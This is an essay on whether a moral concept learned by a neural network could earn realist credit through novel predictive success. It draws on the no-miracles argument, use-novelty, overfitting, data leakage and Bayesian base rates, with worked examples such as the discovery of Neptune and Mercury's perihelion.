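# What would count as novel predictive success for a learned moral concept

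## The no-miracles argument and what it means for a model to learn a moral concept

Scientific realism is the view that well-tested theories give roughly true descriptions of the world, including things nobody can see, such as protons and proteins. Its best-known defence is the no-miracles argument, which holds that a theory's predictive success would be a miracle unless the theory were at least roughly true. Philosophers have debated this argument since the 1970s, nearly always in relation to physics, chemistry or astronomy. A trained AI system is a less familiar case. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In training, it acquires some ability to sort actions as better or worse, including actions that appear nowhere in its training text. Whatever does this sorting inside the model is a learned moral concept. If such a concept led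 to correct predictions that nobody had built into it, a realist might want to give it the credit that physicists give a successful theory. Whether that would be right depends on what the argument requires and what the model has learned.

### From success to truth

The argument takes its name from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1975 remark, quoted in Bastianelli's *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Putnam's *What Is "Realism"?* (1975) describes his opponent as a positivist who treats talk of electrons, curved space-time and DNA as a device for calculating what people will observe. The realist objects that the positivist cannot explain why the calculations keep coming out right if none of these things exist. If they do exist, the explanation is easy, because the theories are then partly true accounts of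 how they behave.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some theories succeed. They yield true predictions about things people can observe, often with great accuracy.
2. If such a theory is at least roughly true, its success is what one would expect.
3. If the theory is far from the truth, its success is a coincidence on the scale of a miracle.
4. No other available explanation of the success is as good as the theory's being roughly true.
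5. So it is reasonable to believe that the theory is roughly true.

Step 5 is worded cautiously because, as Musgrave points out in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, the best available explanation can still be false. We therefore can't validly infer that an explanation is true from its being the best, but we can reasonably believe it tentatively.

Most of the trouble is in step 4. Bas van Fraassen, the leading critic, holds that science needs only theories that get the observable facts right, and that nobody has to believe the rest. Musgrave answers that "the observable facts are as if the theory were true" merely restates the success and so cannot explain it. Van Fraassen has another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* reports: theories compete, scientists drop the ones that fail, and it is no wonder that the survivors work. The entry's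 author doubts that this is enough, because one can still want to know why this particular theory works. For a trained model, though, van Fraassen's reply has real force. Training is a selection process that a computer runs through an enormous number of small steps, and the finished model fits its training data because the procedure kept altering whatever did not fit. Nobody needs truth to explain that. (A separate objection, that the argument ignores how rare true theories are to begin with, bears on how much a success would show.)

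### Why realists ask for novel predictions

Putnam wrote of success in general. Psillos, who has written a history of the argument, notes that its original authors put no special stress on novel predictions, and that Musgrave made them the test in 1988. The pressure to do so came from Larry Laudan, who in the early 1980s listed theories that had been successful in their day but were false, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the caloric theory of heat. If false theories succeed this often, success is weak evidence of truth.

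Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, replies that Laudan's standard of success was too low. Anyone can make even a wild theory fit the known facts by writing the right consequences into it. If a successful theory must also have produced novel predictions and belong to a mature field, much of Laudan's list no longer qualifies. Psillos concedes that the caloric theory and the nineteenth-century ether theories of light meet both requirements, even though physicists have abandoned them.

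Musgrave uses a small example to show why fitting known data gives a theory little support. A scientist guesses that one quantity, P, depends linearly on another, Q. She measures P as 3 when Q is 0 and as 10 when Q is 1. These measurements give the line's intercept and slope, so she arrives at P = 7Q + 3. The formula "predicts" both measurements correctly, but this is unimpressive because she used them to construct it. If she then measured P at Q = 5 and found 38, the formula would have correctly predicted a result she had not used. Musgrave therefore counts a fact as novel for a theory when nobody used it to construct the theory.

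Alai, in *Bayesian “No Miracle Argument” and the Priors of Truth*, also requires that the predicted fact be unlike the facts used to build the theory, because simple extrapolation can account for similar ones. By this standard, even the measurement at Q = 5 would count for little.

### Neptune

The standard example is the discovery of Neptune. By 1845 Uranus had nearly completed its first orbit since astronomers identified it as a planet. According to NASA, its path showed irregularities that Newton's law of gravitation could not fully explain from the known bodies. Either the law failed far from the Sun or something unseen was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in England independently assumed the law was correct and worked on the second possibility.

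Astronomers ordinarily use the masses and orbits of the planets to calculate where they will appear. Le Verrier had to work backwards, using Uranus's small deviations from its expected path to calculate the mass and orbit of a body that would cause them. He simplified the problem by assuming that the unknown planet lay in the plane of the Earth's orbit and by starting from a distance about twice that of Uranus. According to the American Physical Society, he presented a predicted position to the French Academy on 31 August 1846. On 23 September, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched for the planet at the Berlin Observatory and found it within an hour, about one degree from the predicted place.

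Le Verrier's calculation succeeded in two ways, and the second is stronger evidence. It accounted for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but he had chosen Neptune's orbit to produce that result, just as the scientist with two measurements chose her line to fit them. It also predicted Neptune's position without using any sighting of Neptune.

Alai calculates the chance of guessing Neptune's position to within one degree. The guess would have to fall within a 2-degree range out of 360 on each of two axes, so the chance is 1/180 × 1/180, or 1 in 32,400 (about 0.00003). He contrasts this with a false theory that implies an even number on the next turn of a roulette wheel, which will be right about half the time. But the Neptune figure makes a lucky guess look too unlikely. The sky spans only 180 degrees from pole to pole, and a correct calculation by area gives a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000.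 Astronomers also knew that planets stay close to the plane of the Earth's orbit. A guesser who knew this had only one axis to get right, with a chance of about 1 in 180. So how miraculous a lucky guess would be depends on what a sensible person could have guessed without the theory.

Alai argues that the prediction's success needs explaining even though the hypothesis implied it. Very few possible hypotheses imply anything so improbable, so we need to explain how the astronomers found one that did. They could not have built it to give the right position, because they did not know that position, and they are unlikely to have picked it at random. Alai concludes that their method tends to lead to true hypotheses.

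But Le Verrier's account was partly wrong. He put the planet's average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, and it is about 30. ESA's *23 September* (2004) notes that the calculated orbits diverge from the real one fairly quickly, and that a search a few years earlier or later would have found nothing near the predicted place. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident.

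Realists deal with such cases by crediting parts of a theory rather than the whole. Musgrave's example is the false claim that all swans are white, which works for European bird-watchers because part of it, that all European swans are white, is true. Le Verrier was right that a large unseen planet beyond Uranus was pulling on Uranus from a certain direction in the 1840s, and this was enough for Galle to find the planet. In Alai's example, someone believes that Zeus makes it rain when the barometer is low. The forecasts will be good, but they need only the claim that rain follows a low barometer, so they don't support the belief in Zeus. Any claim about a learned moral concept has to meet the same objection, because a correct prediction supports only what the predictor needed to make it.

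### How a model acquires a moral concept

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. In the first stage, the training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it assign probabilities to the next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next word more probable. No one tells the network what is right or wrong at this stage. But human text is full of praise, blame, advice and excuses, and a network will better predict the next word of "He took the coins from the blind man's cup, and his sister was…" if it distinguishes internally between stealing and borrowing.

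Often a second stage of training follows. Researchers collect short descriptions of acts, ask people to label each one acceptable or wrong, and continue training the model until its answers match the labels. The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the label a person chose. A probability of 0.6 gives an error of 0.51, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Training reduces this error, which measures how well the model predicts people's labels, not whether the acts were wrong. If the labels had come from people who saw no wrong in slavery, the same procedure would have fitted the model to their judgments.

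The learned concept is spread across the network's weights, and nobody can simply look it up. But while the network processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. We can think of this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Sometimes a concept corresponds fairly well to a direction in this space, so that sentences about cruel acts lie further along it and sentences about kind ones further back. A moral feature is a learned moral concept that researchers locate inside a network, usually as a direction like this.

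Researchers find such a direction with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. They run a few hundred or a few thousand labelled descriptions through the network and record the activations at one layer. They then look for a weight for each activation, plus a constant, such that the weighted sum is high for acts people marked wrong and low for the others. A standard function turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, with two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of about 0.82 that people would mark the act as wrong. The probe's weights are the direction. The probe's accuracy on descriptions it was not fitted to shows how well the direction generalizes.

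A probe's high accuracy has two limits. First, it shows that the probe can read the distinction off the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers push the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers change accordingly. Second, the probe finds whatever best separates the labelled examples, which may be something that merely accompanies wrongness in them, such as words for violence or an angry tone.

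### What the concept might answer to

Suppose the network has the feature and uses it. Philosophers still disagree about what a moral concept, in a person or in anything else, has to get right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* covers most of the positions. Naturalist realists say the concept has to match facts that science studies, or that at least fit with science, so goodness might turn out to be a natural property, as water turned out to be H2O. Non-naturalists say it has to match real moral facts that are not natural and that science cannot settle. Ideal-observer theorists say it has to match what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. Expressivists say there is no fact for it to match, because a moral claim expresses an attitude, such as approval or disgust, and does not describe anything. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims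 are attempts to state facts, but say those facts do not exist.

For a concept inside a model, three hypotheses are worth keeping apart.

- The property hypothesis: the learned concept tracks a moral property that does not depend on what people currently judge.
- The judgment hypothesis: the concept tracks regularities in what people judge, and nothing further.
- The artefact hypothesis: the concept tracks accidental patterns in the training data.

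Suppose the wrong acts in a set of labelled examples happen to be the secret ones. A model that has learned only this pattern will do well on the examples but will also condemn a man who secretly plans a birthday party for his wife. The artefact hypothesis is true of that model, and a few well-chosen cases will reveal this. The property and judgment hypotheses are much harder to tell apart, because people's judgments may be a response to a moral property, in which case a model that learned from the judgments could have learned to track the property through them. The two hypotheses predict different verdicts only where people are mistaken. Expressivists and error theorists will say that the property hypothesis is false of every possible model. Naturalists and non-naturalists can both accept it, and so can ideal-observer theorists, since what an ideal observer would approve of does not depend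 on what people happen to approve of now.

A physicist can test whether a model trained only on thermometer readings has learned about temperature or only about thermometers. She can put a tray of ice in a room that the model places above freezing and see whether the ice melts, which is evidence that doesn't come from a thermometer. With a moral concept, the training data and the probe's labels are both human judgments, and researchers test the model on new cases by asking people for more judgments. Someone who accepts the judgment hypothesis expects the model to get these right just as much as someone who accepts the property hypothesis, so the moral property may add nothing to the forecast, just as Zeus adds nothing to a forecast of rain. Predicting the opinions people will hold in fifty years would not help, because those are judgments too. It is unclear what a model that learned from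 human judgments could predict besides more human judgments. The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that anyone needs moral facts to explain any observation, and if he was right, there is no moral equivalent of the ice test.

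## When a prediction made by a trained model counts as novel

A moral concept learned from human judgments may only be able to predict other human judgments. But some of those judgments are much further from its training data than others, and correctly predicting a distant one should count for more. Philosophers of science have several accounts of what makes a prediction novel. They developed these accounts for theories, so each needs adapting before it applies to a trained model.

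Machine-learning researchers call every output of a model a prediction, including the label it gives to a photograph it was trained on. Philosophers would call that accommodation, which means fitting data that was used to build the theory or train the model.

### Novelty in time and novelty in use

On the oldest account, a predicted fact is novel if nobody knew it when the scientist built the theory. Neptune's position clearly has this kind of novelty, called temporal novelty. Karl Popper held roughly this view, but he also wanted predictions to be risky, meaning that we would have expected something else without the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes by whether they led to facts that nobody had known.

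The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly forward over the centuries. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but by the end of the nineteenth century astronomers knew that Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree, unexplained. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the same figure from general relativity. If a prediction is novel only when it comes before the discovery of what it predicts, this success counts for little, because astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades. Few physicists have seen it that way, since Einstein adjusted nothing in his equations to produce the 43 arcseconds.

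Elie Zahar used the case in 1973 to argue that what matters is the part a fact played in the theory's construction. Most philosophers now adopt a version of his idea that matches Musgrave's standard, under which a fact has use-novelty if nobody used it to build the theory, even if everyone knew it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, considers this clearly the better criterion. A prediction keeps whatever makes it valuable even when the theorist could have looked up the answer but didn't use it.

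Douglas and Magnus's *State of the field* lists Mercury among the cases that scholars keep re-examining. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. The mismatch with the known figure was one of Einstein's reasons for dropping that version. That figure therefore helped him choose between versions, although it set no number in the final equations. Similarly, machine learning researchers routinely train several models, test each on the same labelled examples that were not used in training, and choose the best. Those examples help determine the final model, although they never change a weight.

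For a trained model, a fact is temporally novel if it came about after researchers collected the training data. It is use-novel if no one used it to adjust the weights or to choose among models.

Some philosophers object that use-novelty makes a theory's standing depend on its author's state of mind. Jarrett Leplin could not see how a theorist's hopes and intentions could bear on the evidence. This objection is much weaker for a trained model, because a training procedure has no intentions and anyone with access to the training set can search it. It is still hard to check what a large language model was trained on, because the training set contains trillions of words, companies seldom publish it, and a search for one sentence will not find its paraphrases. Dates help because text written after the training data was collected can't be in it, though a fact's date adds nothing to its weight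 as evidence.

### What the training data can support

John Worrall, the philosopher who did most to develop use-novelty, gave it a basis that doesn't depend on anyone's biography. A general theory usually has free parameters, which are numbers it leaves open and scientists set using data. The wave theory of light, for example, leaves open the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. You can calculate it by passing the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands beyond them. The bands are then almost certain to agree with the theory, because wider bands would have given a longer wavelength. So the measurement supports this wavelength over others if light is a wave, but it doesn't support the claim that light is a wave. If the same wavelength then gives the right bands for a single slit, that result supports both the wavelength and the claim that light is a wave.

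Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give an example small enough to work through. Two rival formulas for a quantity z each have three free parameters:

M: z = ax + by + c

N: z = dx + ey² + f

Suppose three measurements show that z is 6 when x = 1 and y = 2, 8 when x = 2 and y = 3, and 12 when x = 2 and y = 4. M and N each have only one setting that fits all three, which is z = −2x + 4y for M and z = −(6/7)x + (4/7)y² + 32/7 for N. Both fit perfectly, so if they were equally plausible before the measurements, they still are. A fourth measurement, at x = 3 and y = 4, gives z = 10. M gives 10 there and N gives about 11.1, which rules out N.

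A neural network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, plays the role of the general theory. Its weights are the free parameters, and the training set fixes them. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) similarly describe training in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* as selecting one setting of the weights from all those the architecture allows. On Worrall's rule, the training labels support the chosen setting over the others, but they don't support the idea that a network of this kind captures wrongness.

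Gerhard Schurz argues that if a general theory can be made to fit every possible outcome of an experiment, no outcome confirms it (summarised in Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz 2014, *Introduction*). Networks come close to being this flexible. Reversing the signs in the last layer of a moral classifier makes it label as wrong every act it previously labelled acceptable, so the same architecture could have fitted the opposite labels.

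But Worrall's rule is too strict as a general principle. Steele and Werndl show that it holds neatly only in special cases, such as their example in which measurements contain no random error. In other cases, scientists can often use the same data both to set a theory's parameters and as evidence for or against the theory. Steele and Werndl describe a study of air humidity between 1973 and 2003 in which climate scientists used one set of observations both to estimate how strongly human and natural influences were acting and to reject a model with natural influences alone.

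Mayo (2014), a philosopher of statistics, examines cases where researchers build a hypothesis from data and then count the same data as evidence for it. This is sometimes harmless, as when a class's average test score is calculated entirely from the scores, which support it as strongly as anything could. Mayo's criterion, as Votsis and colleagues report it, is whether such a good fit would have been very improbable if the hypothesis were false. A false average would not have fitted the scores, but a network that had learned some accident of its training data would have fitted the labels as well as one that had learned what makes acts wrong. So Worrall's verdict on training data holds for moral concepts, but for Mayo's reason rather than his.

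### Why held-out examples are a weak test

The usual way to test a model is to train it on a random part of the data and measure its error on the rest. The held-out items are use-novel if nobody used them to choose among models. But they come from the same source as the training items.

Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to detect breast-cancer metastases in small patches of lymph-node tissue from a Dutch hospital. They measured the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen cancerous patch above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. The network scored 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on nearly 35,000 patches from another hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

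They count correct answers on the held-out slides as pure accommodation. On their account, training selects a network for patterns and not for individual images, and the held-out slides contain the same patterns as the training slides, including the marks of one hospital's staining. They count correct answers on the other hospital's slides as a mixture of accommodation and novel prediction, because those slides share the signs of cancer but not the staining. Calling the held-out results "pure" accommodation goes a little far, since a network that had merely memorised its training images would do badly on those slides. Doing well on them is evidence that the network did more than memorise, but it can't reveal that the network relies on a quirk shared by all the slides from that hospital.

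Moral data could easily contain such a quirk. For example, the wrong acts might be exactly the secret ones. If researchers hold out a random fifth of those data, the same pattern holds there, so a model that has learned only to detect secrecy gets every held-out item right. By Mayo's criterion, the test gives no evidence against the artefact hypothesis, because the model would have passed whether or not that hypothesis was true.

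Pizzochero and Ratti propose a score for how far a case lies from the training data. They compare the network's activations for the new input with those for the training inputs and take the average distance to the nearest ones, scaled so that 0 means a duplicate and 1 means nothing in common. With ten nearest neighbours, the median score was 0.11 for patches from the other hospital that the network got right and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The network was also less confident when the score was higher. On this evidence, a trained model is least likely to succeed on cases far from anything in training, where a realist would value success.

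The score has a serious weakness for moral concepts because it relies on the network's own activations, and a good concept groups unlike cases together. If a network had really learned what cruelty is, its activations for a cruel act on a space station would be close to those for a cruel act on a farm in its training data, so its verdict on the space station would score as hardly novel. It is better to judge the distance from outside the network, by how the test cases differ from the training data.

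### A scale of novelty

The table lists possible predictions of a hypothetical model trained on short descriptions of lies, thefts and broken promises, which American adults labelled acceptable or wrong. It orders them roughly by distance from the training data.

| What is new | Example | What a success would tell against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the item | The same raters' verdict on keeping a lost umbrella, after training on similar acts | Memorising the examples |
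| The wording or the people | Verdicts on the same acts retold as teenagers' text messages, or Nigerian adults' verdicts on the original descriptions | Reliance on one style of writing or on one group's habits |
| The kind of case | Whether people think it wrong to sell a kidney | A separate rule for each familiar type of act |
| The date | The share of people who will call octopus farming wrong in ten years' time | Copying answers that people had already given |
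| The kind of quantity | Which factories will lose most staff next year, going by the model's ratings of how they treat workers | Having learned only how people answer moral questions |

The kidney question is an out-of-distribution case, meaning it differs in kind from the cases in the training data. The factory prediction goes furthest because the outcome isn't a moral judgment. In this respect it resembles the prediction of Neptune from the motions of Uranus.

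The order is only approximate. Changing the raters can also change the right answer, so a model that fails to match Nigerian raters may still predict American raters' verdicts exactly. Researchers need to know how much the two groups agree before they can draw conclusions from the failure.

Testing a model on data that appeared after its training may add little novelty by itself. Pizzochero and Ratti tested ESM-2, a model from Meta that learned from protein sequences as language models learn from text, and whose training data date from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that entered a public database in 2026, hid 15 per cent of each sequence and had the model fill the gaps. For the correct answers, the median distance from a sample of the training sequences was only 0.17, because most new entries in the database are relatives of old ones. Next year's survey on lying will likewise closely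 resemble this year's, so a forecast of later opinion is a real test only where opinion changes.

Pizzochero and Ratti think a trained model cannot predict something that shares nothing with its training data, except by luck, since nothing in training would connect the case to the right answer. They contrast this with general relativity. Einstein was constrained by the data and also by principles he did not extract from it, such as the equivalence principle, which treats gravity and acceleration as locally indistinguishable. Part of what the theory implies about starlight comes from those principles. A network's only constraints beyond its data are general-purpose ones, so nearly everything it gets right rests on patterns in that data. A moral philosopher who reaches a verdict nobody expected by reasoning from the principle that we should treat like cases alike is closer to Einstein in this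 respect than the network is.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a practical reason to care whether data were used to build a theory. Someone who is free to adjust a theory to the data can end up fitting the errors in the data as well.

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = 2x + 1, and four slightly inaccurate measurements give y = 1, 2, 5 and 6 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best-fitting straight line is y = 1.8x + 0.8, which misses each point by 0.2 or 0.6. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, passes through all four points exactly. At x = 4, where the true value is 9, the line gives 8 and the cubic gives 1. Even between the measurements, at x = 0.5, the cubic is off by 1 and the line by 0.3.

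Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to estimate how well a formula will predict new data. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the formula gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm equals minus half the sum of the squared differences between the formula's values and the data, plus a constant that can be ignored because it is the same for both formulas. For the line, the squared differences add up to 0.8 and there are two parameters, so the score is −0.4 − 2 = −2.4. The cubic fits every point exactly but has four parameters, so it scores −4. The line therefore has the higher score, even though it fits the data less well.

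Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor, who built her theory on part of the data and predicted the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who used all the data from the start. If we can inspect both theories and calculate their scores, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't. If we can't, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit.

Neural networks can overfit too. Douglas and Magnus recall Paul Churchland's example of a network that learns to tell rocks from mines by sonar. With too much internal structure, it can store each training echo separately and then fail on new ones. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting, because large networks often have more weights than training examples, fit noisy data exactly and still do well on new cases. *What is overfitting?* (2021) traces the puzzle to two meanings of "overfitting".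 In one sense a model overfits when its error is much higher on test data than on training data, and in the other when a simpler model would generalise better. Akaike's score would subtract a billion points from a network with a billion weights, so researchers measure the test error instead.

### Whether novelty matters once the test error is known

If measurement can determine whether a model has overfitted, the order in which researchers used the data may no longer matter. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that it rarely or never does. Besides measuring error, he recommends using more data, because accidental patterns fade as a sample grows. He also favours cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into, say, five parts, fit the model to four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. They can then use all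 the data both to build the model and to evaluate it.

Syrjänen compares two researchers working with two independently gathered datasets of 200 points each. One fits a model to the first dataset and predicts the second reasonably well. The other fits a model to both. Both cross-validate, and their models are public and about equally simple. He sees no good reason to prefer the model that made the prediction, and some reason to prefer the other, because it was fitted to more data. He grants novel prediction a small advantage only when evaluators know little about the model and its methods, the sample is small, and the effect may not be real.

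Douglas and Magnus had argued that formulas such as Akaike's rest on assumptions that cannot be checked with the formulas themselves, and that a successful prediction gives some assurance that the assumptions hold. Syrjänen replies that cross-validation works almost everywhere without such special assumptions. This is a good but limited answer, because ordinary cross-validation does assume that future cases will come from the same source as the present ones. That assumption is in doubt when someone claims that a model has learned about wrongness and not just about one group's answers to one questionnaire.

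In one of Syrjänen's examples, researchers used brain scans to estimate people's ages, with an error of around four years within their sample. The error was twice as large on scans from another country and a different scanner, and it fell when they added some of the new scans to the training data. Syrjänen uses this to argue for training on more varied data, which makes sense if the aim is an accurate tool. But the researchers discovered the problem only because they tested the model on the new scans before training on them.

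There is another reason why Syrjänen's concession applies more widely than he suggests. He expects scientists to publish their models so that others can judge them directly. Publishing a neural network's weights doesn't allow this, because nobody can simply look up what the network has learned. In practice, its evaluators are like people who have not seen the model, and even Hitchcock and Sober allow that such people can learn something from a successful prediction.

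Dellsén sees an advantage in using data that already existed when a scientist framed a hypothesis to fit them, because the scientist is less likely to have doctored them to suit the hypothesis. Tests of a model's moral verdicts face a milder form of this problem. Researchers who collect new judgments after seeing the verdicts can, without being dishonest, word the questions in a way that favours the model. A survey that predates the model avoids this, but its results may be in the model's training data.

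### How moral answers leak

That last possibility is a form of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches a model through its training or design. In the most obvious cases, the same item or a near-copy appears in both the training set and the test set. Less obvious kinds can also affect moral tests.

A language model's largest source of training data is the text it learns from before anyone shows it a label. People have written verdicts, with reasons, on almost every moral case a researcher is likely to think of. Trolley problems, in which someone can turn a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, fill thousands of pages. Selling a kidney is a new kind of case relative to the labelled examples for the model in the table. But philosophers and economists have argued about kidney sales for decades, and a language model's training text probably includes those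 arguments, so its correct answer may be recall. So we have to judge novelty against everything the model learned from, including the unlabelled text.

Designers' choices let known answers influence the result. When they choose which acts to include, they often drop those on which raters disagree, which leaves the cases where everyone already knows the answer. If they fit probes to several layers of a network and report the probe whose verdicts look most sensible, their moral views have helped to select the result, much as the known advance of Mercury's perihelion helped Einstein choose between versions of his theory. Designers can prevent this by writing down their choices before they see any verdicts.

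Public benchmarks become less reliable with use. Once a test and its answers are online, they can end up in the next model's training text. Even if that never happens, repeated attempts can inflate the best score. Suppose a team tries twenty probes on the same 200 items, and each probe's true accuracy is 70 per cent. Each score will typically be within about three percentage points of 70, but if the probes' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will on average score about 76 per cent. If the team reports only that score, the probe will seem more accurate than it is.

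The last route is preference training, in which developers adjust a language model so that its replies match those that people rate highly. Raters reward tact, fairness and the avoidance of harm, so this training teaches moral opinions directly, whatever the model learned before. It can also add opinions from after the model's text ends. A model whose text stops in 2023 may have had preference training in 2025, and may then appear to predict opinions that its raters already held. Models trained only on old text avoid this problem if nobody adjusts them afterwards, though later writing can slip into their training data too.

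Researchers can close most of these routes by taking a model from before preference training, freezing it and publishing its verdicts on newly written cases. People who have not seen the verdicts should then collect the human judgments. The unlabelled text is much harder to deal with, because a case written today may depend on an argument published in 1970.

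## How much a successful prediction would show

Suppose a model correctly predicts a large set of new moral judgments after researchers have kept all the answers from it. This would be a miracle, according to the no-miracles argument, unless the model's moral concept were at least roughly right. "Miracle" here means a very low probability, which supports a conclusion only when compared with other probabilities.

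### Bayes' rule and the prior

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let T be the claim that a theory is at least roughly true, and S the claim that it has made a successful prediction. Then:

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is the prior, the probability someone gives to T before learning of the success. P(S | T) is the probability of the success if the theory is true, and P(S | not T) is the probability of the success if the theory is false. The result, P(T | S), is the posterior, the probability that person should give to T afterwards. Realists who use the no-miracles argument hold that P(S | T) is high and P(S | not T) is tiny, but the argument leaves out the prior.

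The philosopher Colin Howson objected in 2000 that leaving out the base rate is a familiar mistake, the base-rate fallacy. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate it with a medical test. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one ill person and about 50 healthy people test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, or 2 per cent. In experiments, even physicians have mistakenly answered 95 per cent.

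The positive result is still evidence, since it raises the probability of illness about twentyfold. Magnus and Callender accept that a successful prediction can likewise make a theory more probable. But the theory may still not be probable enough to justify believing it.

A sufficiently improbable prediction can make up for a low prior. Alai works this out for the discovery of Neptune, estimating that a lucky guess had a 0.00003 chance of success. A prior of 0.02 then gives a posterior above 0.99, and even a prior of 0.0001 gives 0.77. With a chance of 1 in 180, which is fairer to a guesser who knew where planets travel, the posteriors fall to about 0.79 and 0.02. With the lower prior, the discovery then provides about as much support as the positive medical test.

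Golemon and Graber (2023), in *A deductive variation on the no miracles argument*, try to infer truth directly from the improbability of success. In one of their examples, someone uses two premises about an urn of balls to correctly predict the weights of two balls. If either premise were false, each prediction would have a 50 per cent chance of coming true, so both would come true 25 per cent of the time. Golemon and Graber conclude that the premises are 75 per cent likely to be true. By Bayes' rule, that is correct only for someone who started with a probability of about 0.43 that the premises were true. Someone who started at 0.05 should end at about 0.17.

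Some realists, including Psillos, deny that the no-miracles argument is about probabilities in this sense. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, answers that a probabilistic reading is the natural one. A realist's confidence in a theory is also hard to make sense of if the theory has no probability.

Magnus and Callender argue that the realist faces a dilemma about the prior, the share of our theories that are true. If we can find out this share independently, we don't need the no-miracles argument. If we can't, the realist has to assume that the share is large, which is what the critic denies. Doctors can check the results of a disease test because infected people eventually develop symptoms, but the only sign that a theory is true is its continuing success.

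Alai proposes taking the prior from the record of scientific method. He counts two basic hypotheses about the layout of the solar system, one of them true, and five or six models of the atom. But this count requires knowing which hypotheses are true. The hypotheses recorded in history books are also probably better than the ones left out.

### The record of a whole field

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann offered a reply in 2018 that doesn't require knowing which theories are true. They use how often theories in a research field make successful predictions to estimate the chance that a new theory from the field will succeed. Nyström (2025) explains and defends this reply in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory*.

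The success rate sets a lower bound on the prior. Both true and false theories can succeed, so a theory's overall chance of success can't exceed the chance that it is true plus the chance that a false theory succeeds. The prior is therefore at least the success rate minus the chance that a false theory succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 100 theories tested in a field have succeeded and that a false theory has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. The prior is then at least 0.25. If true theories always succeed, the prior is about 0.26, and a new theory that passes its test has a posterior of about 0.88. If 100 theories are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, more results would improve the estimate.

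Magnus and Callender think nobody could fairly sample all the theories that scientists have considered. If we count only the theories that mature sciences now accept, nearly all will be successful, because scientists chose them partly for their success. Nyström replies that a rough range for the base rate may be enough. Dyck, in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, is more pessimistic about any purely probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument.

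Nyström also answers two objections from the philosopher Florian Boge. Boge asks why some success among a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece should make us trust a new forecaster just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström replies that if we know nothing else about her, we should treat her as a random pick from the group, and that anyone who expects her to do worse should give a reason. Boge also objects that many successful theories in a field may contradict one another, in which case most of them are false. Nyström accepts this possibility but says it counts against a different assumption, that false theories seldom succeed.

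Moral theories fit Boge's second description well. The theory that we should maximise welfare contradicts the theory that we must not use people merely as means, yet both imply that cruelty, theft and most lies are wrong. Either would predict people's verdicts on everyday cases quite accurately, but at most one is true. So their success would show mainly that false moral theories can also predict people's judgments.

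A similar difficulty affects any record of trained models. Suppose researchers build 100 moral classifiers and 90 of them predict held-out judgments well, which looks like a better record than physics could offer. If a concept that tracks only what people judge would also pass 90 per cent of the time, the lower bound on the prior is 0.9 minus 0.9, or zero, and building more classifiers will not raise it.

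Moral concepts don't have the kind of record that Dawid and Hartmann's reply needs. Counting the moral thinkers whose unpopular views later won general acceptance wouldn't supply one. We remember these thinkers because their views won, and nobody has a list of all the equally confident thinkers whose views were never accepted. Counting later acceptance as success also assumes that opinion moves towards the truth.

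Another version of the argument concerns methods. Magnus (2011), in *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes’ Predictivism*, separates the claim that one theory's truth explains its success from the claim that scientists' reliable methods explain their successes in general. He says that the objections he made with Callender apply most readily to the first. Neural-network training has a long record in medicine, biology and other fields. This record supports the claim that training finds regularities in the labels people supply. In medicine, doctors have other ways of checking that the labels are right, so a network that reproduces them well has learned something about cancer.

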